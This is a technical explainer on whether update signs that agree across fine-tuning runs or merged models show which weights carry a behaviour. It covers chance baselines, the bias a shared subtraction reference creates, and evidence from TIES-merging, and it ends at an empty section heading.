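# Sign agreement of weight updates across training runs as evidence of what a model has learned

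## What is a parameter update, and what might agreement between runs show?

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Training a language model usually has two stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a general model. Fine-tuning then trains that model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples to teach it a behaviour, such as sorting customer complaints or reasoning in Greek. Fine-tuning changes most of the weights a little, and the finished model contains no record of which changes produce the new behaviour and which are incidental.

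To find out what a model has learned, or to undo one piece of it, we need to distinguish the weight changes that produce a behaviour from incidental ones. One proposal is to run the same fine-tuning several times, with different random choices each time, and look for the weights that move in the same direction in every run. As with repeated measurements, whatever recurs is presumably real and the rest is noise. However, changes that don't contribute to the behaviour may also recur.

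### The update and its signs

Training works through a loss, a single number that measures how bad the outputs are on the training examples. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, the slope at which the loss rises as that weight rises. Gradient descent moves each weight against its slope:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇L(θₖ)

Here θₖ is the list of all weights after k steps, ∇L is the gradient, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A positive slope pushes the weight down and a negative slope pushes it up. The update is the whole displacement from the start of fine-tuning to the end:

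Δ = θ(after) − θ(before)

Papers also call the parameter update the delta or the task vector. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, proves that when fine-tuning consists of a single step computed on the whole dataset, the update is exactly the gradient times −η, so its signs are the reverse of the gradient's. Over many steps the relationship is less direct, because each gradient is computed at different weight values. A weight can also rise early and fall later, and the sign of its entry in the update records only the net change.

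A made-up network with six weights is enough to illustrate the relevant quantities. Three training runs, A, B and C, start from the same weights and differ only in their random choices.

| Weight | Start | Update, run A | Update, run B | Update, run C | Majority sign | Sign with larger total magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.03 | + (3 of 3) | + |
| 2 | −0.30 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.04 | − (3 of 3) | − |
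| 3 | 0.80 | +0.02 | −0.02 | +0.01 | + (2 of 3) | + |
| 4 | −0.10 | +0.01 | +0.01 | −0.04 | + (2 of 3) | − |
| 5 | 0.20 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | − (3 of 3) | − |
| 6 | −0.60 | −0.02 | −0.01 | +0.02 | − (2 of 3) | − |

Each entry in an update has a sign, which gives the direction of the move, and a magnitude, which gives its size. In *TIES-Merging*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) write the whole update as a vector of signs multiplied entry by entry with a vector of magnitudes. An entry of exactly zero has no direction, and such entries can be common. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, Khan, R and P (2026) fine-tuned a decision model of 421 million weights, stored in half precision, and found 16% of the weights bit-for-bit unchanged because small moves had rounded away. They counted sign agreement only over the entries that both models had changed. If zero were given a sign, every pair of unmoved weights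 would count as an agreement.

The sign of an update can differ from the sign of the weight. In run A, weight 4 goes from −0.10 to −0.09, so its update is positive although the weight stays negative. Weights seldom change sign. In *Sign Lock-In*, Sakai and Ichikawa (2026) trained a language model from scratch and found that the share of weights whose sign differed from its initial value typically stayed well below one half, because a weight has to pass close to zero to change sign. Fine-tuning moves weights much less than training from scratch does. In Khan and colleagues' model, the update was 0.44% as long as the weight vector. The signs of finished weights would therefore show very high agreement across runs, nearly all of it because the runs started from the same weights, so the comparison has to be between updates.

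Compression results give some reason to expect the signs to be informative. *BitDelta* (2024) compresses a fine-tune by replacing each matrix of the update with its signs and one shared scale. With the scales tuned, the compressed models came within 1–2 points of the full fine-tune on a truthfulness benchmark and a school mathematics benchmark. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (2025) instead gives each row or column its own scale. Three models compressed this way averaged 70.2, 71.7 and 71.0 on five benchmarks, against 69.3, 71.3 and 70.7 uncompressed. So most of the individual magnitudes can be discarded. But both methods keep the sign of every entry, so they don't show whether any particular sign matters. Results from DARE, which zeroes a random share of the entries and rescales the rest, suggest that many do not.

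### What a seed changes

A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices. In fine-tuning, it usually determines the order of the training examples, the dropout masks (which parts of the network are randomly switched off at each step) and the starting values of any newly added weights. It doesn't affect the pretrained model, the set of examples, the loss, or the optimiser with its learning rate and number of steps.

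Even a very small number of new weights can affect a model's scores. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) added a final layer of 2,048 random weights to BERT, a language model with 340 million weights. They used one seed for the layer's starting values and another for the data order. They trained with every combination of 25 seeds of each kind on three datasets and 15 of each kind on a fourth, for a total of 2,100 runs. Starting values and data order contributed about equally to the spread in scores. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and learns a low-rank addition to them, the product of two small matrices B and A. Training therefore changes only the new weights, and the seed sets the starting values of A.

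A seed may not control all the randomness in a training run. In the training pipeline behind *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed controlled the starting values and dropout but was never passed to the routine that shuffles the data, so all three runs read their examples in the same order. Runs that share this source of noise would presumably agree more than independent ones. Conversely, the notebook described in *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) fixes all its seeds but may still not reproduce every trained weight exactly, because it does not force the graphics processor to repeat its arithmetic bit for bit.

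### Four ways to measure agreement

Pairwise sign agreement is the share of entries that have the same sign in two runs. In the invented network, runs A and B agree on five of six entries (83%), A and C on four (67%), and B and C on three (50%). Sign agreement can also refer to a single entry, where it means the share of runs that have the majority sign for that entry. For weight 3, that share is two thirds.

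Only weights 1, 2 and 5 meet the stricter requirement of moving in the same direction in all three runs. The consensus mask is the set of weights whose update sign agrees in at least a chosen share of the runs, so these three weights form the mask when that share is 100%. Lowering the share to two thirds would admit all six weights, because at least two of any three nonzero signs must match. A threshold is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of runs.

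A magnitude-weighted vote adds up the sizes of the upward and downward moves separately and picks the direction with the larger total. At weight 4, the result differs from a simple majority vote because one large downward move outweighs two small upward ones. TIES-merging uses this rule to choose its signs.

Cosine compares the directions of two whole updates. It multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the two lengths:

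cos(Δ, Δ′) = Σᵢ ΔᵢΔ′ᵢ / (‖Δ‖ ‖Δ′‖)

The cosine is 1 for updates in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. It is 0.73 for A and B, 0.47 for A and C, and 0.39 for B and C. B and C match on only half their signs, the rate expected by chance, yet they point in broadly similar directions because they agree on weights 1 and 2, where the updates are large, and large entries dominate a cosine. All three runs also agree on the sign of weight 5. Its updates are tiny, so they barely affect the cosine, but weight 5 counts as much as weight 1 in any count of signs.

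### When an entry matters to a behaviour

None of these measures involves behaviour. To connect entries with behaviour, someone has to change the weights and run the model. There are two ways of doing it. One keeps only the chosen entries of the update and puts every other weight back to its pretrained value, which *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) calls grafting. The other reverts the chosen entries and leaves the rest of the fine-tune in place. With m as a mask that is 1 at the chosen entries and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry:

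keep: θ(before) + m ⊙ Δ

revert: θ(before) + (1 − m) ⊙ Δ

In run A, keeping only the updates to the unanimous weights 1, 2 and 5 gives a network with weights (0.54, −0.33, 0.80, −0.10, 0.19, −0.60). Reverting only those updates gives (0.50, −0.30, 0.82, −0.09, 0.20, −0.62). Entries of an update are behaviour-relevant if keeping them alone reproduces the behaviour, or if reverting them changes it.

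The "or" is needed because the two tests can give very different results. Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to recognise patterns in financial charts, which raised its accuracy from 13.6% to 98.5%. Reverting the updates to one component (the value and output projections of the attention layers) did not change accuracy, though it did shrink the margin by which the right answer won. Keeping only those updates gave 82.2%, about four fifths of the gain. A researcher who looked only at accuracy after reversion would have called the component irrelevant, but other updates could evidently support the same predictions when these were removed.

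### The proposal as an argument

Set out with its premises, the proposal runs as follows.

1. Every run learns the behaviour.
2. The behaviour needs the same weights moved in the same direction each time.
3. Everything else in the update varies at random from run to run.

Therefore, given enough runs, the entries whose signs keep agreeing are the ones that carry the behaviour.

A researcher can check whether every run learned the behaviour by testing each model's outputs, and can then discard the failures. On the three smaller datasets of Dodge and colleagues, a fraction of the runs did about as well as a model that always guesses the most common label. The behaviour needs to be defined with some care, because runs can learn the same habit but differ in skill. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained one configuration with three seeds to reason in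 Greek. All three runs reasoned in Greek, but they scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on benchmark accuracy, a spread wider than any effect of data or recipe the researchers had measured.

Runs with equal scores can also behave differently. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor of BERT, with five seeds per task and compared the answers item by item. Pairs of runs gave the same answer on 98% of items in a sentiment task, but on only 72% in a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Khan and colleagues found milder disagreement between seeds of one recipe, which averaged 92% on English test questions, though two of them differed on 9.5% of all test decisions. The claim that something was "learned in every run" is therefore safe for little beyond a narrow behaviour that someone has measured in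 each run.

The following sections test the other two premises, which would lead to opposite errors if they were false. If the behaviour does not need the same weights each time, the consensus mask misses weights that matter. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) contains a hint of this. It fine-tuned CLIP five times on each of two image tasks, varying only the seed, and added one update from each task in all 25 possible pairings. Accuracy hardly depended on which pair it used, so the updates for each task were interchangeable in effect. They may have been the same update, but different sets of changes that did the same job would also give this result.

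If the rest of the update does not vary at random, the mask takes in weights that have nothing to do with the behaviour. Khan and colleagues treat an update as a signal plus independent noise, and the premise amounts to writing run r as

Δ(r) = b + n(r)

with b the part that produces the behaviour and n(r) the noise of that run. A more cautious version has a third term, Δ(r) = b + c + n(r), where c is common drift, movement that every fine-tuning run of a given kind shares whatever it teaches. Adjusting to the length or layout of the training texts might be an example. More seeds average away n. They do nothing to separate b from c, because both are there every time.

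### Agreement between what?

Work on sign agreement makes three comparisons that are easy to confuse. TIES-merging compares finished updates from different tasks to build one model that can do them all. When two tasks change a weight in opposite directions, a vote determines the direction of the merged update. *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020) introduced the AND-mask, which compares gradients from different environments during a single run. An environment is a part of the training data collected under its own conditions. At each step, the AND-mask takes one gradient per environment, all computed at the current weights, and applies only the entries whose signs agree across enough environments. The proposal examined here compares finished updates from runs that use the same task and dataset but different seeds.

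Results from one kind of comparison do not always hold for another. Suppose every complaint marked "urgent" in a training set contains an exclamation mark. Runs with different seeds train on the same complaints, so they can all learn to rely on the exclamation mark, and updates to the weights that detect it may agree in sign as well as any others. Repeating the run does not guard against this. An AND-mask might catch it if one environment contains urgent complaints without exclamation marks.

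Updates from different tasks also provide a check on common drift. If runs trained on different tasks agree about as much as runs trained on the same task, most of the agreement is unrelated to the behaviour being taught. Khan and colleagues had both kinds of pair, with four runs of a plain recipe that differed only in seed and five specialist models with altered data or training settings, all from one starting checkpoint.

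## How much sign agreement would chance produce?

Two unrelated updates agree on the sign of about half their entries, since there are only two signs. Agreement of 66% between two runs may still be no more than chance would produce, because the level that unrelated runs reach depends on how many runs there are, what was subtracted from them and which entries were counted. The formulas for this level come from ordinary statistics, and worked figures without a named source are the author's own calculations.

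### Random signs

Suppose each run moves each weight up or down with equal probability, independently of the other runs. Whatever sign the first run has at an entry, each of the other k − 1 runs matches it with probability 1/2, so all k runs agree at a share of entries equal to

P(unanimous) = 2^(1−k)

By chance, the updates to a given weight would all have the same sign 50% of the time with two runs, 25% with three and 6.25% with five. In a model with 7 billion weights, five runs would therefore all agree on about 437 million entries even if they had learned nothing in common. With ten runs, the expected number falls to about 14 million, and it takes 34 runs to bring it below one. The same arithmetic applies to an AND-mask, with environments in place of runs.

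The count of 437 million would also vary very little by chance. If the entries are independent, its standard deviation is only about 20,000, so a count of 438 million would be about 25 standard deviations too high. Statistical significance is therefore a poor guide here, because in a model this large even a trivial departure from chance is easy to detect.

Relaxing the threshold for agreement raises the chance baseline quickly. At least four of five signs match by chance at 37.5% of entries, at least nine of ten at 2.1%, and at least eight of ten at 10.9%. The average share of runs with the majority sign is also above one half by chance, because that share is never less than half at any entry. It is 75% for three runs, 69% for five and 62% for ten.

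Rounding can distort all of these figures. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) describes a first round of fine-tuning runs that stored their weights in a 16-bit format, and 77–98% of those weights never changed. If pairs of unchanged weights counted as matches, two unrelated runs of this kind would agree at 62–96% of entries, even if the unchanged weights were randomly placed in each run. Leaving out every entry that is zero in any of the runs restores the baseline of 2^(1−k).

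### From cosine to sign agreement

Real updates from the same starting point usually have some direction in common, so coin flips are too low a baseline for most purposes. If the entries of two updates follow a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero, their cosine c determines how often the signs agree:

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π

The formula follows from what is usually called Sheppard's theorem, although Stieltjes found it earlier, as Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010) point out in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*. The theorem gives the probability that two Gaussian variables with correlation c are both positive, 1/4 + arcsin(c)/(2π). They are both negative equally often, so the probability that their signs match is twice that. The formula also follows from geometry. If the angle between two updates is θ, with cosine c, a random direction has components of opposite sign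 along them in a fraction θ/π of cases, so the signs agree in the remaining 1 − θ/π.

For three runs with the same cosine c between every pair, the probability that all three signs agree is 1/4 + 3 arcsin(c)/(2π). Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020) note in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex* that no general closed formula exists for four or more variables, so the five-run column below comes from numerical integration.

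| Cosine between runs | Two runs agree | Three runs unanimous | Five runs unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% |
| 0.03 | 51.0% | 26.4% | 7.5% |
| 0.2 | 56.4% | 34.6% | 15.5% |
| 0.42 | 63.8% | 45.7% | 28.1% |
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% |

These cosines cover much of the range that researchers have found between seeds. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) reports 0.026 for LoRA updates to a model that predicts brain scans from films. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) reports 0.14 to 0.24 for low-rank updates to image-text models. Khan and colleagues' full fine-tunes had a cosine of 0.42.

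A cosine that seems substantial can produce few extra sign matches. At a cosine of 0.2, two runs agree on only 6 more entries in 100 than chance would produce. The difference grows with more runs. At 0.42, five runs all agree on the sign of 28% of entries. In the 7-billion-weight model, that is nearly 2 billion entries, compared with 437 million if the signs were independent.

The formula is exact only for Gaussian entries, and it can be far off when a few entries are much larger than the rest. For runs B and C of the six-weight network, it predicts 63% agreement, but the actual figure is 50%. Still, if the measured agreement matches the formula, counting signs adds no information beyond the cosine, and if it is lower, the shared movement is probably concentrated in a minority of entries.

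### The cosine as a share of signal

The cosine is easy to interpret under the signal-plus-noise model Δ(r) = s + n(r), where the signal s = b + c is the sum of the behaviour and the common drift.

Multiplying two such updates entry by entry and adding up gives

Δ(1)·Δ(2) = ‖s‖² + s·n(1) + s·n(2) + n(1)·n(2)

With millions of entries, the last three terms mostly cancel out, because positive and negative products are equally common. Each update has a squared length of about ‖s‖² + ‖n‖². Dividing the first by the second,

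cos(Δ(1), Δ(2)) ≈ ‖s‖² / (‖s‖² + ‖n‖²)

The cosine between two runs' updates estimates the share of an update's squared length that is signal. If the cosine is 0.42, 42% of the squared length recurs across runs and the rest is specific to the individual run. Khan and colleagues used this reasoning to estimate that only about 3% of the difference between a specialist model and a plain fine-tune was due to the specialist's training recipe.

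The cosine does not measure how much of this signal is behaviour and how much is drift. It is also a share of squared length, not of entries, so a value of 0.03 could come from a small push on every weight or a large push on a few.

The model also fails for LoRA, but for a different reason. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* explains that the random matrix A changes little in training, which confines each seed's update to its own set of input directions. Two seeds' updates are therefore nearly unrelated whatever they learn. Their cosine was 0.026, although the changes they made to the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.934. It would be wrong to read that cosine as "2.6% signal", because the seed largely determines the form the signal takes in the weights. The cosine also depends on the learning rate. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich,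 Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) reports that LoRA updates trained with the same loss and two seeds had a cosine of 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest, which the formula converts to 52% and 62% sign agreement.

### When only a few entries carry the signal

The proposal works best if the behaviour depends on a small set of weights that move reliably. Suppose that 1% of entries carry the signal and have the right sign in 95% of runs, while the other 99% are equally likely to be positive or negative. In a model with 7 billion weights, 70 million entries would then carry the signal.

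Comparing two runs shows almost none of this. Signal entries agree in sign 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time, but they are so few that overall agreement is 50.4%. If the noise is Gaussian and equally large at every weight, the cosine similarity between the two updates is about 0.026.

Five runs do better. All five have the right sign at 0.95⁵ = 77% of signal entries, and they are unanimous by luck at 6.25% of the rest:

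signal entries in the mask: 0.01 × 0.774 = 0.77% of the model

noise entries in the mask: 0.99 × 0.0625 = 6.19% of the model

About 11% of the mask is therefore signal, eleven times the share in the whole model, and the rest is noise. The mask has 487 million entries, about 50 million more than chance alone would produce. A researcher could conclude from this excess that the runs share something, but could not tell which entries account for it.

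When the mask keeps only entries whose sign agrees across all ten runs, 76% of them are signal. But adding runs also removes signal entries, because each run is another chance for one to have the wrong sign.

| Runs | Matching signs required | Signal entries found | Share of mask that is signal | Entries in mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 77% | 11% | 487 million |
| 10 | 10 | 60% | 76% | 55 million |
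| 10 | 9 | 91% | 30% | 213 million |
| 20 | 20 | 36% | over 99.9% | 25 million |
| 20 | 18 | 92% | 96% | 68 million |

Requiring all twenty runs to agree in sign gives a nearly pure mask but misses almost two thirds of the signal. Allowing two of the twenty to differ recovers most of the signal with little loss of purity. When more runs are available, it is therefore better to loosen the threshold somewhat than to keep requiring unanimity. With only five or ten runs, no threshold gives a mask that is both nearly pure and captures most of the signal.

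Reliability matters as much as the number of runs. If signal entries had the right sign in 80% of runs instead of 95%, only 11% of them would agree across all ten runs, and 36% of the mask would be signal. Requiring unanimity favours weights whose consistent movement is large compared with their noise. These may not be the weights that matter most to the behaviour, and the mask could omit nearly all the weights behind a behaviour that depends on many small updates.

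All of this assumes no common drift. Suppose that another 10% of entries drift, with the same 95% reliability, for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. One possible cause is weight decay, a routine training setting that pulls every weight towards zero. If ten runs must agree, the share of entries in the mask that reflect the behaviour then falls from 76% to 9%. However many runs are used, that share can never exceed one in eleven, because ten times as many entries drift as reflect the behaviour.

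Altaf makes a similar point about rank, a measure of how many independent directions an update uses. An update must have lower rank than a random matrix to be called structured, but the difference between any two trained models meets that condition. In one of his experiments, training on human preferences produced the same update directions whether the preference labels were genuine or randomly swapped in half the cases. Two such runs could agree well above chance even though one had no consistent preference to learn.

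### Subtracting the same run twice

An obvious remedy for drift is to train one plain model without the behaviour and subtract its update from all the others. This does remove the drift, but it introduces a new source of agreement. If the plain run is Δ(0) = c + n(0), then

Δ(1) − Δ(0) = b + n(1) − n(0)

Δ(2) − Δ(0) = b + n(2) − n(0)

Both differences now contain the plain run's noise, with the same sign. If the behaviour is also absent (b = 0), the three runs share only drift. If each run's noise has variance σ² at every entry, the two differences each have variance 2σ², and their covariance is σ². Their correlation is therefore 1/2, and the arcsine formula gives sign agreement at two thirds of entries.

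There is a way to get the same answer without assuming Gaussian noise. At any given weight, the two differences have opposite signs only if the plain run's value lies between the other two. Any of the three values is equally likely to be the middle one, so this happens a third of the time. With k runs measured against one reference, the signs are unanimous only when the reference is the lowest or the highest of k + 1 values:

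P(unanimous) = 2/(k + 1)

For five runs this is 33%, or more than 2.3 billion entries in the 7-billion-weight model. If the signs were independent coin flips, going from ten runs to twenty would cut unanimous entries by a factor of 1,024, but here their share only falls from 18% to just under 10%. This slow decline is typical of correlated variables. Pinasco and colleagues proved that, for a large number n of variables with pairwise correlation ρ > 0, the probability that all are positive falls roughly as n^(1−1/ρ), which is a power of n rather than an exponential.

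The same problem occurs in other fields. *When normalization induces correlation* simulated three independent measurements for 1,000 individuals. Subtracting the third measurement from the other two raised the correlation between those two from about zero to about 0.5. In weight space, Khan and colleagues subtracted one plain fine-tune from two others that differed only in seed, and the cosine between the two differences was 0.50. Their specialists, measured against the same plain run, agreed on 66.5% of signs, close to the 65.0% that the formula gives for the specialists' cosines. They concluded that the shared reference explained the agreement.

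Clinical trials that compare several treatments with one control group suggest a partial remedy. *Pearls and perils of an implantable defibrillator trial using a common control* gives the correlation between two such comparisons as 1/(1 + m) when the control group is m times as large as each treatment group. The equivalent for updates is subtracting the average of m plain runs. Four plain runs reduce the correlation to 0.2 and chance agreement to 56%, and nine reduce them to 0.1 and 53%.

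Giving each run its own plain control removes the artefact completely, and this is how Khan and colleagues got their 3% estimate. However, it requires twice as many training runs and makes the differences noisier. Subtracting the pretrained weights doesn't introduce the artefact, because they are the exact starting point of every run and contain none of the runs' noise.

### Large entries agree more often

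Many methods, including TIES-merging, first discard the small entries of an update. If the updates have a positive cosine, whatever its source, the remaining large entries would agree in sign more often than the discarded ones, even if they mattered no more.

Two Gaussian updates with cosine 0.45 agree in sign on 65% of all entries. Among the entries that are in the largest 20% by magnitude in both updates, numerical integration gives 96.3% agreement. To be in the largest 20%, an entry must be at least 1.28 standard deviations from zero. Positive entries that meet this threshold in the first update average about 1.75 standard deviations, so their expected value in the second is about 0.8. That is much closer to +1.28 than to −1.28, so the entries that also meet the threshold in the second update are much more likely to be positive than negative.

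Trimming also raises sign agreement at smaller cosines. At a cosine of 0.2, agreement rises from 56% to 78%. Two unrelated runs measured against the same third run have a cosine of 1/2 and would agree on 98% of their large entries. Trimming leaves the baseline at 50% only when the cosine is zero.

Khan and colleagues found 88.4% agreement among the large entries of their specialists, far above one half but below the Gaussian figure. Unequal scales could explain the shortfall, since 6% of the weights accounted for about half of the squared change in their specialist updates. If a single cut-off applies to the whole model, most of the entries in that group count as large, so trimming is much less selective there. With two Gaussian groups in these proportions, each with a cosine of 0.45, about 87% of the large entries would agree in sign. The right baseline for a trimmed update therefore depends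 on how its magnitudes vary across the model, and the safest way to find it is to apply the same trimming to control runs that did not learn the behaviour.

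## What do trimming and sign election in TIES-merging show?

While developing TIES-merging, Yadav and colleagues ran some of the first direct tests of how much the signs of an update matter. The method combines models fine-tuned for different tasks, so it does not directly test what repeated runs of one task have in common.

### Why averaging loses information

Suppose one team fine-tunes a language model to answer science questions and another fine-tunes the same model to detect paraphrases. Merging turns the two into a single model without further training, usually by combining their weight updates. The simplest method averages the updates, while task arithmetic multiplies their sum by a constant λ.

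Averaging can lose information in two ways. If one update raises a weight by 0.06 and another lowers it by 0.05, the average is a rise of only 0.005, and both tasks lose a change they may have needed. A change can also shrink when the updates don't conflict. If one of eleven models raises a weight by 0.06 and the other ten barely move it, the average is again about 0.005.

### Trim, elect, average

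TIES-merging has three steps. The first, trimming, keeps the largest k% of the entries in each task's update and sets the rest to zero. The standard setting is 20%. Let Δ̂ₜ be the trimmed update for task t. The second step elects one sign for each weight i:

γᵢ = sign(Σₜ Δ̂ₜᵢ)

This is the magnitude-weighted vote. The third step, the disjoint mean, averages only the nonzero entries that have the elected sign. If Aᵢ is the set of models with such an entry at weight i,

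mᵢ = (1/|Aᵢ|) Σ Δ̂ₜᵢ, summed over the models t in Aᵢ

The merged model is θ(before) + λm, where λ again sets the overall scale.

The table below gives an invented example with three tasks and four weights. Trimming here removes only the smallest entry of each update, shown in brackets.

| Weight | Task A | Task B | Task C | Total up | Total down | Elected sign | Plain average | TIES, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
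| 1 | +0.06 | +0.04 | (−0.01) | 0.10 | 0 | + | +0.030 | +0.05 |
| 2 | +0.02 | +0.03 | −0.09 | 0.05 | 0.09 | − | −0.013 | −0.09 |
| 3 | (−0.01) | −0.05 | −0.03 | 0 | 0.08 | − | −0.030 | −0.04 |
| 4 | −0.05 | (+0.01) | +0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | − | −0.007 | −0.05 |

At weight 2, task C's entry is larger in magnitude than the opposing entries from tasks A and B combined, so TIES elects task C's sign. It then applies task C's entry in full, which moves the weight almost seven times as far as the plain average would.

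For each weight, TIES-merging elects the sign of the summed trimmed updates, which is also the sign of their average. Compared with averaging them, election therefore changes how far the weight moves, by removing updates with the opposite sign, but never reverses its direction.

Election also differs from a consensus mask because it picks a sign however evenly the models are split. For many weights, only one model's entry survives trimming, and TIES uses that entry as it stands. This would happen for 24% of the weights if trimming kept a random 20% of the entries in each of eleven updates. Because TIES doesn't keep only the weights on which models agree, a good merged model is not evidence that those weights are the important ones.

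### The experiments of 2023

Yadav and colleagues ran most of their tests on T0-3B, a language model with 3 billion weights. They fine-tuned a separate copy on each of eleven tasks with (IA)³, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and learns a much smaller set of numbers that scale the model's internal activations. The eleven models averaged 71.4 on their own tasks, and one model trained on all tasks together scored 73.1. The merged model scored 58.0 with plain averaging, 63.9 with task arithmetic and 66.4 with TIES.

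TIES also did well on models with all their weights fine-tuned. With its settings tuned on held-out data, it beat the best rival method by 0.7 to 3.6 points on two language models and two image models. With fixed settings it was less reliable, scoring 69.7 on the smaller language model against 73.2 for task arithmetic.

Trimming each (IA)³ update to its largest 20% of entries gave about the same average performance over the eleven tasks as keeping all of them. The large entries are therefore enough to reproduce the behaviour, so together they pass the "keep" test of behaviour-relevance. But the result does not show that the other 80% would have been useless on their own, and DARE, which drops entries at random, gives reason to doubt that size is what matters.

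Even after trimming, some weights had remaining updates of opposite sign in different models, and these conflicts became more common as the researchers added models. Chance alone would produce this pattern. If trimming kept a random 20% of each model's updates, and each was equally likely to be positive or negative, 2% of all weights would have a conflict with two models and 46% with eleven. Conflicts were about as common among models fine-tuned on the same task, so they need not mean that different tasks require opposite changes.

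The most direct test of signs used one model at a time. The researchers took the largest 20% or 30% of the entries in a model's weight update and reversed each one's sign with probability p, leaving its magnitude unchanged. Performance fell steadily as p rose and collapsed when most of the signs were wrong. Reversing the signs of the remaining 70% or 80% had little effect.

The test shows that the signs of large entries matter within a single model, at least for (IA)³ updates. But part of the contrast between reversing large and small entries comes from their size. In a Gaussian update, the largest 20% of entries account for 65% of the squared length. Reversing their signs gives an update with a cosine of −0.30 to the original, while reversing the other 80% gives +0.30. A fairer comparison would reverse two sets of entries with the same total squared length.

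Reversing an entry is also harsher than reverting it, because it moves the weight to the opposite side of its pretrained value. A behaviour could survive when an entry is removed but fail when it is reversed. Most importantly, the test involves no second model. The researchers chose the entries by magnitude, so the result cannot show that choosing them by agreement between models would have picked the same ones.

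The researchers also left out each step of TIES in turn and measured the merged model's score on held-out data.

| Version | T5-base, all weights fine-tuned | T0-3B with (IA)³ |
|---|---|---|
| Full TIES | 74.5 | 70.7 |
| Without trimming | 73.0 | 70.6 |
| Without election | 73.1 | 69.6 |
| Without the disjoint mean | 72.6 | 67.5 |
| Without scaling (λ = 1) | 72.0 | 65.5 |

Election added 1.4 points on T5-base, a small language model, and 1.1 points with (IA)³. The disjoint mean and the scaling each added more in both cases. Apart from trimming, every step in the table changes how far the weights move but not their direction. The gain from election therefore comes from moving weights further where models conflict, and it doesn't show that the vote finds better signs.

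In another experiment, the researchers trained one (IA)³ model on all eleven tasks and used the signs of its update in place of the elected ones. The magnitudes still came from the separate models. This raised the merged model's score from 66.4 to 72.0, slightly above the average of the separate models and close to the joint model's 73.1.

Better signs can thus add 5.6 points, but voting among separately trained models did not produce them. This counts somewhat against using agreement as a guide, although the models had learned different tasks. The gain may instead reflect that using the joint model's signs copied much of what it had learned. That model could already do all eleven tasks, and *BitDelta* showed that signs with one scale per matrix can preserve most of a fine-tune.

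Joint models trained on only 32 examples per task helped less. Signs from one trained from scratch gave 66.5, which was no real improvement. Signs from one that started at the average of the eleven separate models gave 67.7, even though that joint model scored only 65.2 by itself.

The researchers also grouped the entries by how many models shared the majority sign. Entries with low agreement tended to be smaller, and this remained partly true after trimming and election. The researchers suggested that high agreement goes with influential parameters, but by "influential" they meant large enough to survive trimming. Any updates with a positive cosine similarity would also show the same pattern. The researchers compared only magnitudes and did not test what the high-agreement entries do.

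### Do sign conflicts explain why merges fail?

If opposite signs cause the damage in merged models, pairs of models with more sign conflicts should lose more accuracy when merged. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion weights, on eight tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, and merged all 28 pairs with five different methods. They compared the accuracy each pair lost with the share of entries in the two models' weight updates that had opposite signs.

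The correlation was not significant for any method, with p-values from 0.38 to 0.88. A measure that accounted for the size of the conflicting entries did no better. Pairs whose internal activations were more similar on the same inputs did lose less accuracy, with a p-value of 0.006 for TIES. The evidence is limited because the 28 pairs come from only eight models, and a sample this small could miss a weak relationship. Even so, activation similarity predicted the outcome of a merge much better than the signs of the updates did.

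Conflict rates may also vary too little to explain much. *Bridging Training and Merging Through Momentum-Aware Optimization* (2025) reports opposite signs at 43% to 45% of entries for all its pairs of GLUE tasks on BERT. The arcsine formula converts these rates to cosines of about 0.16 to 0.22.

The advantage of TIES over simpler methods has not held up well on larger language models. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) ran 384 merges of up to eight PaLM-2 models from Google, with sizes from 1 billion to 64 billion weights. For the largest models already trained to follow general instructions, plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and a combination of DARE with TIES performed about equally well. The researchers suggest that large models have so much spare capacity that resolving interference matters less.

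Cao and colleagues also found no overall advantage for TIES when they merged all eight GLUE models at once. TIES lost more accuracy than plain averaging on five of the eight base models and slightly less on the other three.

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, merged publicly available fine-tunes that were not designed to be merged. They used four Llama and Qwen models, with twelve fine-tunes of each, and measured accuracy on 16 benchmarks. Merging all twelve by task arithmetic raised accuracy over the original model by about 1 point on average, while TIES raised it by only 0.1. Their TIES settings partly explain the gap. They kept 10% of the entries and set λ to 0.1, compared with 1 for task arithmetic, so the TIES models stayed very close to the original.

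These studies show that sign conflicts poorly predict how well two models will merge, and that removing the conflicts often helps little, but none of them shows that signs are irrelevant.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

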